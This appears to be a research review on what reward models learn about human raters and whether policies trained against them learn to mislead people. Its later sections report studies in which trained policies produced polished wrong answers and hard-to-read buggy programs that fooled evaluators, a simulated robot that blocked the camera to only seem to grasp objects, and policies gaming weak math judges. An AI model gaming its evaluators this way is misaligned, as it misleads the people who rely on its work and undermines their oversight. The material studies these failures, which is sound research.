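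Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't work either, if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation. Any explanation of a person's behaviour contains enough information to compute the behaviour. A few more lines of code can then turn the behaviour into a trivial explanation, for instance that the person wanted to do exactly what they did. The trivial explanation is therefore never much longer than the sensible one. Reversing both the wants and the planner also takes very little code, so simplicity barely distinguishes what a person wants from the opposite.

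They also argue that the sensible explanation is probably much longer. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A full explanation of their behavior would have to specify how strong this bias is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This claim is a conjecture supported by examples, and the proofs assume a reasonable choice of programming language.

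People can tell each other's wishes from their mistakes, and they often agree on which is which. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and how they go wrong, and that they did not learn these from observing behaviour alone. In the program example, it would be enough to assume that the raters are trying to follow a written instruction to approve only correct programs. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that errors are random, so any consistent habit counts as a preference, and a taste for attractive maps becomes part of the score.

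From labels alone, a judge can therefore learn that raters approve a certain kind of buggy program, but not that they would regret approving it. For that, it needs outside information, such as the results of a full test suite or general knowledge of what people want from software. A policy trained against the judge might still be rewarded for exploiting the raters' mistake, even if nothing in either system identifies it as a mistake.

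### What else about the raters gets into the labels

The raters in the example follow one fixed rule. Real raters also have expectations, moods and disagreements, and these can affect the labels too.

Expectations about the system are the best-supported case, because an experiment has measured their effect on ratings. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare pairs of video clips from a driving simulator. In each pair, both cars drove legally, but one drove faster and the other more cautiously. Beforehand, one group watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. After attention checks and balancing, each group had 46 people.

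People who had seen the crashes chose the cautious clips more often than people who had seen the good driving. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.015) but small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis also used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence. The experiment is good evidence that such beliefs can affect labels, but weaker evidence of how much they affect ordinary ratings.

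It is sensible to want a car that drives badly to be careful, so the people who had seen the crashes were not necessarily making a mistake. But a judge trained on the clips and the labels has no separate record of what the raters expected, so their beliefs about the car become part of the clips' scores. Dandekar and colleagues studied the effect on the trained policy only in simulation, where artificial raters guided an agent across a small grid with cliffs. When the agent moved at random half the time, its average return was −7.36 with raters who allowed for this and −8.45 with raters who assumed it would move perfectly.

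So far there is only a model of how a rater's state of mind might affect ratings. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that raters under sustained stress may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. There is evidence of psychological strain among content moderators, who do related work, but the paper claims no direct evidence that such strain changes preference ratings.

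If stress makes raters favor comforting answers, it could shift the fitted scores. For example, if raters produce 20% of the labels under stress, and stress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, the overall chance of choosing it rises by 3 points. If that chance was 50% before, it is now 53%, and the fitted score difference goes from 0 to about 0.12. Collecting more labels doesn't remove this shift, because the average has moved. The effects of moods that vary at random in both directions would mostly cancel out.

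Shared working conditions can also make raters' labels correlated, which makes the shift harder to measure but doesn't change its size. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustrations, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between raters in the same group. Their labels then provide only about as much information as 48 independent ones.

When raters disagree, the judge has to average their ratings. Suppose half the raters strongly prefer plan A and the other half strongly prefer plan B. The best-fitting judge gives the plans equal scores, just as it would if every rater were indifferent.

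With three plans, averaging can produce a pattern that no set of scores fits. Suppose a third of the planners rank the plans *A*, *B*, *C*, another third rank them *B*, *C*, *A*, and the rest rank them *C*, *A*, *B*. Two thirds then prefer *A* to *B*, two thirds prefer *B* to *C*, and two thirds prefer *C* to *A*. To match these majorities, *A* would have to score higher than *B*, *B* higher than *C*, and *C* higher than *A*. The best-fitting scores are all equal and predict an even split between every pair, although no planner is indifferent between any two plans.

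Dong and colleagues prove that making a judge more detailed doesn't necessarily solve this problem. A judge that can't distinguish two plans loses information about them, and a more detailed representation reduces that loss. But it can also expose more cycles like this one, which no single score can fit. They tested this trade-off with simple reward models on synthetic data and on people's preferences among jokes, kinds of sushi and chatbot answers. The total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. The error from pooling people's disagreements has not yet been measured in reward models of the size that companies use.

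## Does a judge's knowledge of people come from the ratings or from pretraining?

A judge's information about people can come from its raters' labels or from its base model. The labels are by far the smaller source, and their size is easy to work out.

### How much the ratings can carry

A comparison between two answers has two possible outcomes, so its label carries at most one bit, and *n* comparisons have 2ⁿ possible sets of labels. If the developers fix everything else in advance, including the prompts, the answers, the base model and the random choices in training, then training can produce at most 2ⁿ different judges, one for each set of labels. Knowing which judge training produced can therefore reveal at most *n* bits about the labellers.

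Two preference datasets discussed below contain about 77,000 and 850,000 comparisons. Each comparison's label carries at most one bit, so the labels take up at most 9.6 kilobytes in the smaller dataset and 106 kilobytes in the larger one. That is the size of about 1,600 and 18,000 words of plain text. A language model with three billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 6 gigabytes, more than 600,000 times the size of the smaller dataset's labels.

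In practice, the labels carry less information about people than this. If raters press the wrong button 30% of the time, each label carries at most 0.12 bits about what they meant to choose, so the 77,000 labels carry at most about 1.1 kilobytes. Each label also adds less than half a bit on average if the base model can already predict raters' choices with 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. Some of the remaining information is about the answers rather than people, as with an expert's score for a proof.

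Still, 9.6 kilobytes could hold a lot of useful detail. A three-page description of what a particular planner overlooks would help anyone who wanted to mislead them. In the earlier example of careless raters, 30 labels out of 1,000 were enough to show that the raters stopped after two tests. So the bound leaves room for some damaging facts about raters, but little room for general knowledge of human psychology.

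The bound also covers only the labels themselves. A judge could learn something about people from the prompts and answers, whichever answers the raters chose, because people wrote many of the prompts, and the answers came from people or from models trained on human text.

Some raters also explain their choices, and a few sentences of explanation can carry hundreds of bits. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) collected 3,516 annotations from 599 people, who compared the actions of AI agents that handle private information. Each annotation included a preference, labels for leaked or missing information, and a written reason. Tamber and colleagues used the annotations in two kinds of judge for training agents. One was a language model that was given people's annotations of two reference responses when it scored new responses to the same prompt. The other learned from annotations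 across the whole training set and scored without them. The judge that was given the annotations could work better, but it had the labels as well as the reasons, so the result doesn't isolate the value of the reasons.

### What the base model brings

The base model is by far the largest thing missing from the bound. In the usual kind of judge, as described in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025), this network turns a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers called the hidden representation. The score is a weighted sum of these numbers, as in Hoffman's formula for a clinician's ratings, but the inputs come from a network trained on a large part of the internet. Training on preferences usually adjusts that network as well as the weights in the sum.

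Razin and colleagues worked out how a training step on one answer changes the score of another. For a judge that scores answers from their hidden representations, the effect depends mainly on those representations, while the particular words matter more for a reward calculated from a policy's own probabilities. They trained both kinds from the same six language models on the same data, and the judges that used hidden representations tended to be more accurate on paraphrased and translated answers.

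In this way, a few ratings can have wide effects. Suppose planners reject several reports that flatter the mayor. If the base model already learned to represent flattery in pretraining, the judge can learn from these ratings to score it lower in wordings, and even in languages, that no planner rated.

Some of a judge's likes and dislikes also come from pretraining. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) examined ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma. They had each judge score every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contained about 128,000 tokens for Llama and 256,000 for Gemma.

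When the question asked for the best thing, the scores distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative ones, and the pattern reversed when it asked for the worst. The researchers compare this to framing effects in people, whose judgements can shift with the wording of a question. The judges also overvalued common words.

A bias that resembles a human one is weak evidence that a judge contains a model of humans. The judges might have picked up the bias from raters or from human writing in general. It may also come from the task itself, since a judge that has to pick the best answer has little need for fine distinctions among terrible ones.

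The 2025 search also found systematically low scores for words that name some minority groups. The researchers suggest that these scores may be a side effect of training judges to penalise harmful text. If so, they came from the preference data or the instructions behind it, and not all of a judge's odd behaviour comes from pretraining.

### Love and freedom

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) followed up another pattern in those results. One developer had trained a Gemma-based judge and a Llama-based judge on the same preferences. The Gemma-based judge scored versions of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based judge scored versions of "Freedom" highest. Across all ten judges, the base model accounted for about 27% of the variation in how differently two judges ranked the tokens.

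To test this more widely, the researchers wrote 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They scored words from a dictionary instead of the whole vocabulary. Psychologists use this dictionary to measure two broad kinds of value. Its agency words, such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", concern individual goals, and its communion words, such as "love", "family" and "friendship", concern relationships.

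When the prompt was about the best thing, the Llama-based judges ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based judges did, and the Gemma-based judges ranked communion words higher. When it was about the worst thing, both differences reversed, as expected if the scores reflect something like values. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations.

They were also only relative, because communion words outnumbered agency words among each judge's ten highest-scoring tokens, on average, in both families. The Gemma-based judges averaged five communion words and no agency words, and the Llama-based judges averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

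A second dictionary, which covers five moral themes, gave a less clear result. The Llama-based judges ranked words about authority higher both as the best thing and as the worst thing, and the Gemma-based judges did the same with words about loyalty and sanctity. A real difference in values should have reversed when the question changed from best to worst, so these differences may have more to do with how readily each model accepts certain words.

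The ten judges differed in size and training method as well as in base model, so Christian and colleagues looked for the same agency and communion split in the base models. They checked how likely Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B were to answer with each of 82 nouns from the dictionary. The split appeared in both the instruction-tuned and the purely pretrained versions.

They then expressed the difference between two language models as a reward. If Gemma gives a token probability *p* and Llama gives it probability *q*, the token's score is

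½(*p* + *q*) · (log *q* − log *p*).

To turn Gemma into Llama, training would have to make high-scoring words more likely. The factor ½(*p* + *q*) keeps the score near zero for words that neither model is likely to use. For example, if *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.2, the score is −0.44. If *p* is one in a million and *q* is one in a billion, the difference in logarithms is six times as large, but the score is practically zero.

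On the question about the greatest thing, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models. The Llama models had 1 to 70 billion parameters and the Gemma models had 2 to 27 billion, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

The best evidence comes from judges that Christian and colleagues trained themselves. They started from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and trained both with the same settings on the same data, the 77,000 comparisons in the Skywork collection. Every 1,000 steps, they saved a copy of each judge and searched its whole vocabulary again.

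The gap between the two judges was widest at the start. It narrowed over the first four copies, then stayed roughly constant for the remaining two thirds of training without closing. The ratings moved both judges towards each other. Over the whole run, the Gemma-based judge came to score "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, while the Llama-based judge came to score "families" higher and "accuracy" lower.

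The researchers repeated this with between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from the larger collection of 850,000. The source of the comparisons made little difference, but it took about 100,000 of them to largely remove the gap. By the information bound, that's about 12.5 kilobytes of labels to correct one difference between two base models, and there may be many others that nobody has measured.

More training data may not always close the gap. Judges that another team trained on more than 630,000 comparisons still showed a striking gap. But that team used a technique that preserves the base model's ability to write text, and it may also preserve the base model's leanings, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of more data. A judge built on Alibaba's Qwen leaned even further towards communion than the Gemma-based one, and its gap with the others remained after training on 100,000 comparisons.

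The one-word answers in these experiments are unlike the answers that judges normally score, although the 2025 search found similar patterns in somewhat longer ones. When Christian and colleagues trained their own judges, they trained only a small set of added parameters, which may have left more of the base model intact than full training would. Still, when two judges learn from the same labels, a consistent difference between their scores can't have come from the raters.

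This doesn't show that either judge contains a model of a person. Scoring "Freedom" above "Love" reflects what people have written and which of those texts a company chose for training. The judge therefore passes the origin test, but the people its scores come from are writers who never rated anything. The result isn't evidence either way on whether it passes the structure test.

### Judges without human labels

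If most of a judge's knowledge of people comes from pretraining, developers should be able to build a decent judge without any raters. Wen, Ankner and colleagues did this in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). Their method needs a pretrained model, unlabelled examples and a short description of the task, such as deciding which answer is more helpful. It starts with a few random labels, usually eight, and adds more one at a time, searching for a set in which the model can predict each label well from all the others. It also rules out contradictions, such as ranking *A* above *B* and *B* above *A*. Without that rule, it could give every example the same label, which would be easy to predict but useless.

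On a test of common misconceptions, a model trained on its own labels reached 90.9% accuracy, compared with 92.0% when trained on the correct labels. On a test of helpfulness and harmlessness, scored against the majority vote of four people, the model did better when trained on its own labels than when trained on the labels of individual people.

Wen and colleagues also trained two assistants based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. One learned from a judge trained without human labels, and the other from a judge trained on the human labels that Anthropic uses in production. Another of Anthropic's production judges scored both assistants, and they did equally well on average. The assistant whose judge used no human labels did better on chat and safety, and the other did better on mathematics and code.

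The human labels helped least on chat and safety, which depend heavily on what people want. One would expect the opposite if ratings were the main source of knowledge about people. Wen and colleagues suspect that the labels for mathematics and code were of higher quality.

The approach also works for moral questions. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) reports that a judge trained this way reached 71.3 to 75.4% accuracy on moral judgements, close to that of a judge with human supervision.

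Two further experiments by Wen and colleagues show that pretraining supplies some knowledge of people but not all of it. In one, a model picked which of two blog posts had a male author. It was right 80% of the time, compared with 60% for people, and it had learned to do this without any ratings.

In the other, the researchers pretended to like poems about the sun, and counted a poem as better if it contained the word "sun". The method did no better than guessing. The model could not have learned this preference from human writing, but it could have learned it from a few dozen ratings, since the preference takes very little information to convey. Ratings seem to be indispensable for learning small facts like this that are specific to the raters.

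Li, Fan and colleagues went further in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (October 2026) by freezing the parameters of their base model, Qwen3-VL, which handles both images and text. They trained only a list of weights on its hidden representation. The smallest model had 2,048 of these weights, which take up 4 kilobytes at two bytes each.

The training data came from image captions on the web. A program changed a detail in each caption, such as turning "two brown horses beside a red fence" into "two brown horses beside a blue fence", and the weights were trained to score the original higher. Li and colleagues used human labels only to decide which layer of the network to read. On a benchmark of human preferences, the largest version beat GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, by 6.6 percentage points, and it matched or beat GPT-4o on two others.

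Here the choice of comparisons replaced human ratings. Li and colleagues divided the edited captions into two groups and trained a judge on each. The two judges were about equally accurate on the benchmark, but their scores for spotting made-up details differed by 6.4 points. In another run, they trained a judge to rank human captions above captions written by an AI model. That judge did worse than chance on one benchmark and consistently picked captions with more made-up details. It had apparently learned to recognise human style instead of accuracy. Developers can therefore put information about people into a judge without collecting ratings.

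All of these judges had some human influence. People wrote the captions and task descriptions, and Li and colleagues used versions of Qwen already tuned to follow instructions. That tuning may have involved human preferences. But the results show that much of what judges do does not require raters' labels.

### Looking inside judges

The evidence so far concerns the scores that judges give. Researchers have also examined judges' internals, which bears more directly on whether a judge contains a representation of a person.

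One tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network that rewrites the first network's activity as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and try to work out what it stands for.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, trained judges on about 102,000 safety comparisons and broke the judges' activity into 16,384 features. They looked for features whose activity differed between chosen and rejected answers. The top feature responded to harmful, explicit or discriminatory content. To test whether such features mattered, they flipped the labels of the comparisons where the features' activity differed most between the two answers, and trained new judges. The new judges were much worse at safety but hardly any worse at ordinary chat.

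The features that Shi and colleagues describe are all about the content of answers, and none is about a rater. But they had GPT-4o rate the leading features for relevance to safety and kept only those with top marks, so they would probably have discarded a feature such as "the rater will skim this part".

*SparseRM* (2025) builds a judge from features that a chat model already has. Four of the ten features that best separated true answers from false ones were about whether a statement is correct, including one for untrue remarks. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) puts a sparse autoencoder inside the judge so developers can trace a score to a few features. *RewardExplainer* (2026) trains a separate model to explain a judge's scores and uses the explanations to find biases.

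Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used a simpler tool, the probe, on five judges in *One Bias After Another*. To find how a judge represents hedging, for example, they fed it the same answers with and without the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They averaged the hidden representations of each group and subtracted one average from the other, which gave a direction in the network's activity that roughly represents hedging. They then removed that direction from the representation and checked how the scores changed.

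Before the correction, the judges' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed uncertainty. Removing the direction reduced this bias in all five judges. Similar corrections reduced the bias for length and, in some judges, for an answer's position in a list. Average accuracy on a general benchmark fell by less than one percentage point.

Agreement with the user was harder to remove. Fein and colleagues took questions that a judge got right and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The judges then favoured the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement also reduced agreement with users who were right, or caused other problems, so the judges' use of the user's opinion seems hard to separate from useful information.

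This is the closest these studies come to a representation of a person's beliefs. To favour an answer because the user believes it, a judge needs some trace of that belief, but the trace could be as shallow as a match between the answer and a phrase in the prompt. The person is also the user in the conversation, who may have nothing in common with the raters.

Judges also pick up information about machines. Fein and colleagues found weak correlations between judges' scores and how typical a text was of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual models. The researchers attribute them to the many model-written answers in the preference data.

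Finding a direction or component that seems to represent something doesn't establish what it does. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared two ways of locating a preference within a judge. One measures each component's direct contribution to the final score. The other replaces the component's activity with its activity on the rejected answer and measures how much the score changes. In one example, the last layers contributed most directly, but replacing the activity of the first layers changed the score by far the most. The average rank correlation between the two measures was −0.26 over three examples from one judge and about zero over three from another. Six examples is a small sample, but the results are a good reason to ask for an intervention before believing that anyone has found a particular representation.

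Nadaf also found directions for six concepts, including agreement, confidence and hedging. In one of the judges, adding any of the six raised the score. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, so these directions probably share something more general, and their labels may not be accurate.

### Does the judge contain its raters?

None of these researchers looked for a separable representation of the rater, and none reports one. It also seems that no one has published a test of whether individual raters' identities or mistakes can be read from an ordinary judge's internals. The lack of such a finding is therefore weak evidence that judges don't represent their raters.

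*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) put questions from public opinion surveys to seven judges, converted their scores into shares for each answer, and compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The order of the groups, from closest match to furthest, was similar for most of the judges, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The closest match was with people from the American South with less formal education.

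These judges' outputs match some groups better than others, but we can't tell from the comparison whether the raters or the base models were responsible. Elle also tried to steer the judges towards a group's preferences by naming the group in the prompt, and found no evidence that this overcame their existing leanings. This is some evidence against the judges having a model of different groups that they can use when prompted, since naming the group should then have moved the scores in the right direction.

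Some systems do represent individual raters, because their designers supply information about each one. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) explains that a model given only the item can at best predict the average response across all raters. If the model also receives a description of the rater, or some of that person's earlier ratings, it can predict how that person will respond.

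A very small model can learn raters' tendencies from ratings alone. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) includes a model that receives no text, only identification numbers for raters and items. It learns a short list of numbers for each rater and each item, and uses them to predict ratings. A rater's list is a separable part of the model that represents that person, and replacing it with another rater's list gives that rater's predicted rating. The case for passing the structure test is therefore stronger for this model than for any of the large reward models above, although its lists describe only a person's tendencies, not their beliefs or attention.

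In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), language models also predicted individual people's labels much better from the person's identification number than from their age, gender, race and education. These attributes helped a lot only when nobody else had the same combination. The models seem to have used the unique combination to identify the person, without learning anything about how people with those attributes tend to rate.

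An ordinary judge isn't told who the rater is, but it may still be able to learn about more than the average rater. In some collections of ratings, the person who writes the prompt also rates the answers, so the judge could infer something about the rater from the prompt. The experiment with blog posts shows that language models can infer personal characteristics from writing. A judge could therefore learn that people who write in a certain style like a certain kind of answer. Whether ordinary judges do this is an open question.

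### The task and the source of feedback

Garrabrant, who co-wrote the 2019 argument against human models, later discussed with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, how much mutual information an AI system has with people. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The bound of one bit per comparison limits how much of a judge's mutual information with its raters can come through the labels.

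Shah thinks how much knowledge of people a system needs depends mainly on what the system is for, and much less on where its feedback comes from. A physics system needs little, even if people give it feedback, while a sales or marketing system needs a lot, whoever trains it.

Garrabrant replied that the kind of feedback matters too. In many proposals for safe AI, people check both a system's results and how it reached them. Even if the task has nothing to do with people, the checkers' views about good reasoning may be full of human peculiarities. Shah largely accepted this, saying that feedback on results can be fairly independent of people, but feedback on the process probably carries much more information about them, unless there is some neat standard for good reasoning that isn't specifically human.

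Shah suggested that feedback on the process might increase the amount of human information tenfold for physics and by 1% for marketing. Both figures are illustrations, and Shah said the tenfold one was made up. Garrabrant agreed that the addition would be small in marketing, but thought it might still bring the system closer to manipulation, partly because a system that already reasons about people is hard to oversee.

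DeepSeek's experts gave feedback on results by scoring proofs, and on process by rating the judge's written analyses. Those ratings could bring the experts' ideas about what makes a criticism fair or relevant into the training data. In the privacy study, by contrast, the task itself is about people. Whether an agent should mention a colleague's illness in an email depends on what people find acceptable, so even feedback on results contains a lot of information about them.

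Shah's claim applies best to a system that learns about people mainly through its task and feedback. A judge built on a language model has already learned about people in pretraining, before it receives any task. A proof judge and a marketing judge with the same base model start with the same knowledge of human psychology, and the task affects how much of that knowledge helps predict the labels.

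### A small judge and a large one

Suppose the transit team collects 5,000 comparisons from its planners. The labels carry at most 625 bytes of information. The team could train a small judge from random initial weights, with four inputs for each plan: average journey time, number of transfers, cost and length of the report. This judge could learn that planners forgive a high cost when the report is short, but it could learn nothing about flattery, because none of its inputs describes it. Apart from the choice of inputs, everything the judge contains about planners came from those 625 bytes.

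The team could also fit a language model to the same 5,000 comparisons. The labels carry no more information than before, but the judge now reads the whole report. It can respond to flattery, confident wording or the name of a famous architect, even in kinds of report that the planners never rated. How it responds in those reports depends partly on the base model, so another team with the same ratings and a different base model might get a judge that scores those reports differently.

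If the team trained the small judge on labels from Holliday's formula instead of the planners' labels, the judge would lose almost all its information about the planners. The language model judge would also lose what it had learned from those labels, but it could keep most of what its base model had learned about people.

A base model may know a lot about people that never affects the judge's scores, such as what city planners tend to overlook. Training on ratings teaches the judge to use this knowledge only where it helps predict the labels, or where it happens to be represented close to something else that does.

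## Can a judge that represents nobody still teach a policy to mislead people?

A policy can learn to mislead people even if neither it nor its judge represents a person. Raters approve some wrong outputs, and a judge fitted to their ratings learns to approve the same kinds. Training then makes the policy more likely to produce whatever the judge approves, including wrong outputs. People will often approve these too, because the judge got its standards from people.

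Camouflage evolves in much the same way. Birds eat the moths they notice, and after enough generations the surviving moths are hard to see, although no moth knows anything about birds' eyesight. Training likewise needs only the judge's scores. It reinforces answers that score well, whether they did so because they were right or because raters would have missed the mistake.

### Plain errors and polished errors

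Suppose a policy gives three kinds of answer, and a judge approves each kind as often as the raters do.

| Kind of answer | Approval rate | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Plainly wrong | 20% | 40% | 0% |
| Wrong but polished | 70% | 10% | 50% |

Before training, raters approve 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 60% of the answers. Out of every 100 answers, 50 are wrong and raters approve 15 of those, a false positive rate of 30%. If training turns every plain error into a polished one, approval rises to 80% and the false positive rate to 70%, but still only half the answers are correct. Approval also becomes weaker evidence of correctness, because the share of approved answers that are correct falls from 75% to 56%. The raters are as careful as before, but they now see more polished errors, which they are worst at judging.

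Training should favor correct answers where the policy can find them, because they score even higher than polished errors. On questions the policy can't answer, training favors polished errors over plain ones. Suppose all the wrong answers in the table belong to such questions, and the policy starts with four plain errors for every polished one. The judge approves polished errors 3.5 times as often as plain ones. If each round of training keeps only the approved answers and the policy learns to reproduce their proportions, the odds that an error is polished multiply by 3.5 each round. The polished share of errors then rises from 20% to 47%, 75% and 91% over three rounds.

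A related limit applies when developers don't train the policy further but sample many answers to one question and keep one that the judge approves. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) analyzes this mathematically for a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts. If the answers to that question have the mix in the "before training" column, the chosen answer is correct about 75% of the time, and sampling more answers doesn't raise that figure. False positives limit accuracy however many answers are sampled, whereas rejecting good answers only means that more samples are needed. A judge that approved no wrong answers and only 45% of the correct ones would still find a correct answer among 20 samples 99% of the time. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, reports that false positives also generally do more damage than false negatives in training.

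### Two unit tests in place of a judge

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested the argument on real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They distinguished three rewards: whether an output is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and the score that the policy receives in training. Developers want the first but train on the third, which usually only approximates the second.

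In one task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's unit tests, 34 on average. Wen and colleagues recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to evaluate each answer, and 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes to evaluate each program and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts.

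For question answering, the researchers trained policies against two judges. They fitted one to people's ratings of arguments about such passages, and the other to general preferences between chatbot answers. They didn't have enough ratings to fit a judge for programming. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own, 2.4 per program on average, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the problem's two simplest unit tests.

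| Reward used in training | Change in human approval | Human error rate | Human false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific judge | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Question answering, general judge | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The false positive rates cover only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain their increase.

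The programming result matters most here because two unit tests can't represent anyone. They have no learned parameters, and the only information they contain about people is the decision to use two tests and to make them simple. Yet their results had a correlation of 0.59 with human ratings, almost as high as the 0.63 between one person and another, and higher than the 0.49 between true correctness and human ratings. So this "judge" does well on the target test and fails the structure test. It closely resembles the two-test judge in the earlier example of careless raters.

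Before training, the policy's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, they could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests, although the policy had no access to those tests. In one case, an evaluator judged the trained policy's program correct even though it passed only 27% of the full set of tests. The untrained policy's program for the same problem passed 58%, but its clear layout made the error easy to find. The trained policy's wrong programs were generally harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on their tests.

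The experiment shows only that the judge did not have to supply a model of people. The policy may already have had one. It started as a language model trained on code, and that training may have given it a good deal of information about how programmers check their work.

An older case involves a policy that could hardly have known anything about people, since it had no language and started out acting at random. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. People compared clips of its behaviour, and a reward model learned from their choices. The robot put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. This is a single anecdote, but it is very unlikely that the policy behaved this way because it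 understood its evaluators.

Theory supports the anecdote. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof by Lang and colleagues that when people see only part of the situation, training on their feedback can lead to "deceptive inflating", where the policy makes its work look better than it is.

To find out whether the reward was responsible, Wen and colleagues also ran a control in which they repeated the training with true correctness as the reward, so an answer had to be right and a program had to pass every test. On 160 of the original 250 questions, correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate went up much less than it had when the reward imitated human ratings. In question answering, nothing rewarded the policy for a good explanation, and its explanations were generally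 unconvincing. Heavy training therefore makes errors convincing only if convincing errors earn reward.

### How much came from the set-up?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found serious problems with the question-answering experiments. The judge received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but not the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding persuasive but couldn't check it. The policy saw only the first few hundred tokens of the passage, which, according to GPT-4o, left out the information needed to answer 86 to 88% of the questions. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the policy learned to choose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

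They then gave both the judge and the policy the full passage, switched to a newer base model and had the policy reason before answering. This time accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the judge's score rose too. When they kept the new model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the score rose. They tested only the general judge and did not repeat the human evaluations, so we don't know whether the improved policy's remaining errors would mislead people.

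*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original authors. They say that they withheld the passage deliberately, to imitate raters who have no time to check long documents, and that truncation is common in training software. The critics point out that the original paper mentions neither the withholding nor the truncation, and that both would make misleading answers more likely.

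This dispute is mostly about how often ordinary training meets the conditions of the selection argument. In the example above, polished answers became dominant only on questions that the policy couldn't answer. In the experiment, cutting the passages put most of the questions in that group, and hiding the passages from the judge left it little basis for scoring correct answers higher. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They doubt that the experiment is good evidence of how large the effect is in normal training, and for question answering they seem to be right.

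The programming result holds up better. About a third of the problem descriptions exceeded the policy's input limit, and a 384-token limit on its programs may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But in the LessWrong version, the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect, though they did not rerun the programming experiment.

### Later experiments in mathematics

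Two studies from 2026 use mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. Their judges are language models asked for a verdict, not trained on ratings of these solutions. The studies use these judges instead of people to test for misleading outputs, so they provide evidence about how training affects a judge's verdicts, and only indirectly about people.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small policies on school problems against judges that saw the policy's solution but not the reference answer. On new problems, a judge with 3 billion parameters went from accepting 57% of the smallest policy's answers to accepting 91%, while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. A judge with 1 billion parameters came to accept nearly every answer, and accuracy fell to 2%. With a judge of 7 billion parameters, the acceptance rate rose less, from 47% to 58%, and accuracy stayed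 the same.

Some of the errors were ordinary. The strongest judge accepted a solution that correctly works out how many pictures each of three children drew, but then adds 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

Wang's control rewarded true correctness instead, which raised the larger policy's accuracy by about 5 percentage points. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even with this reward, so the judges may have contributed little to its failure to improve under them.

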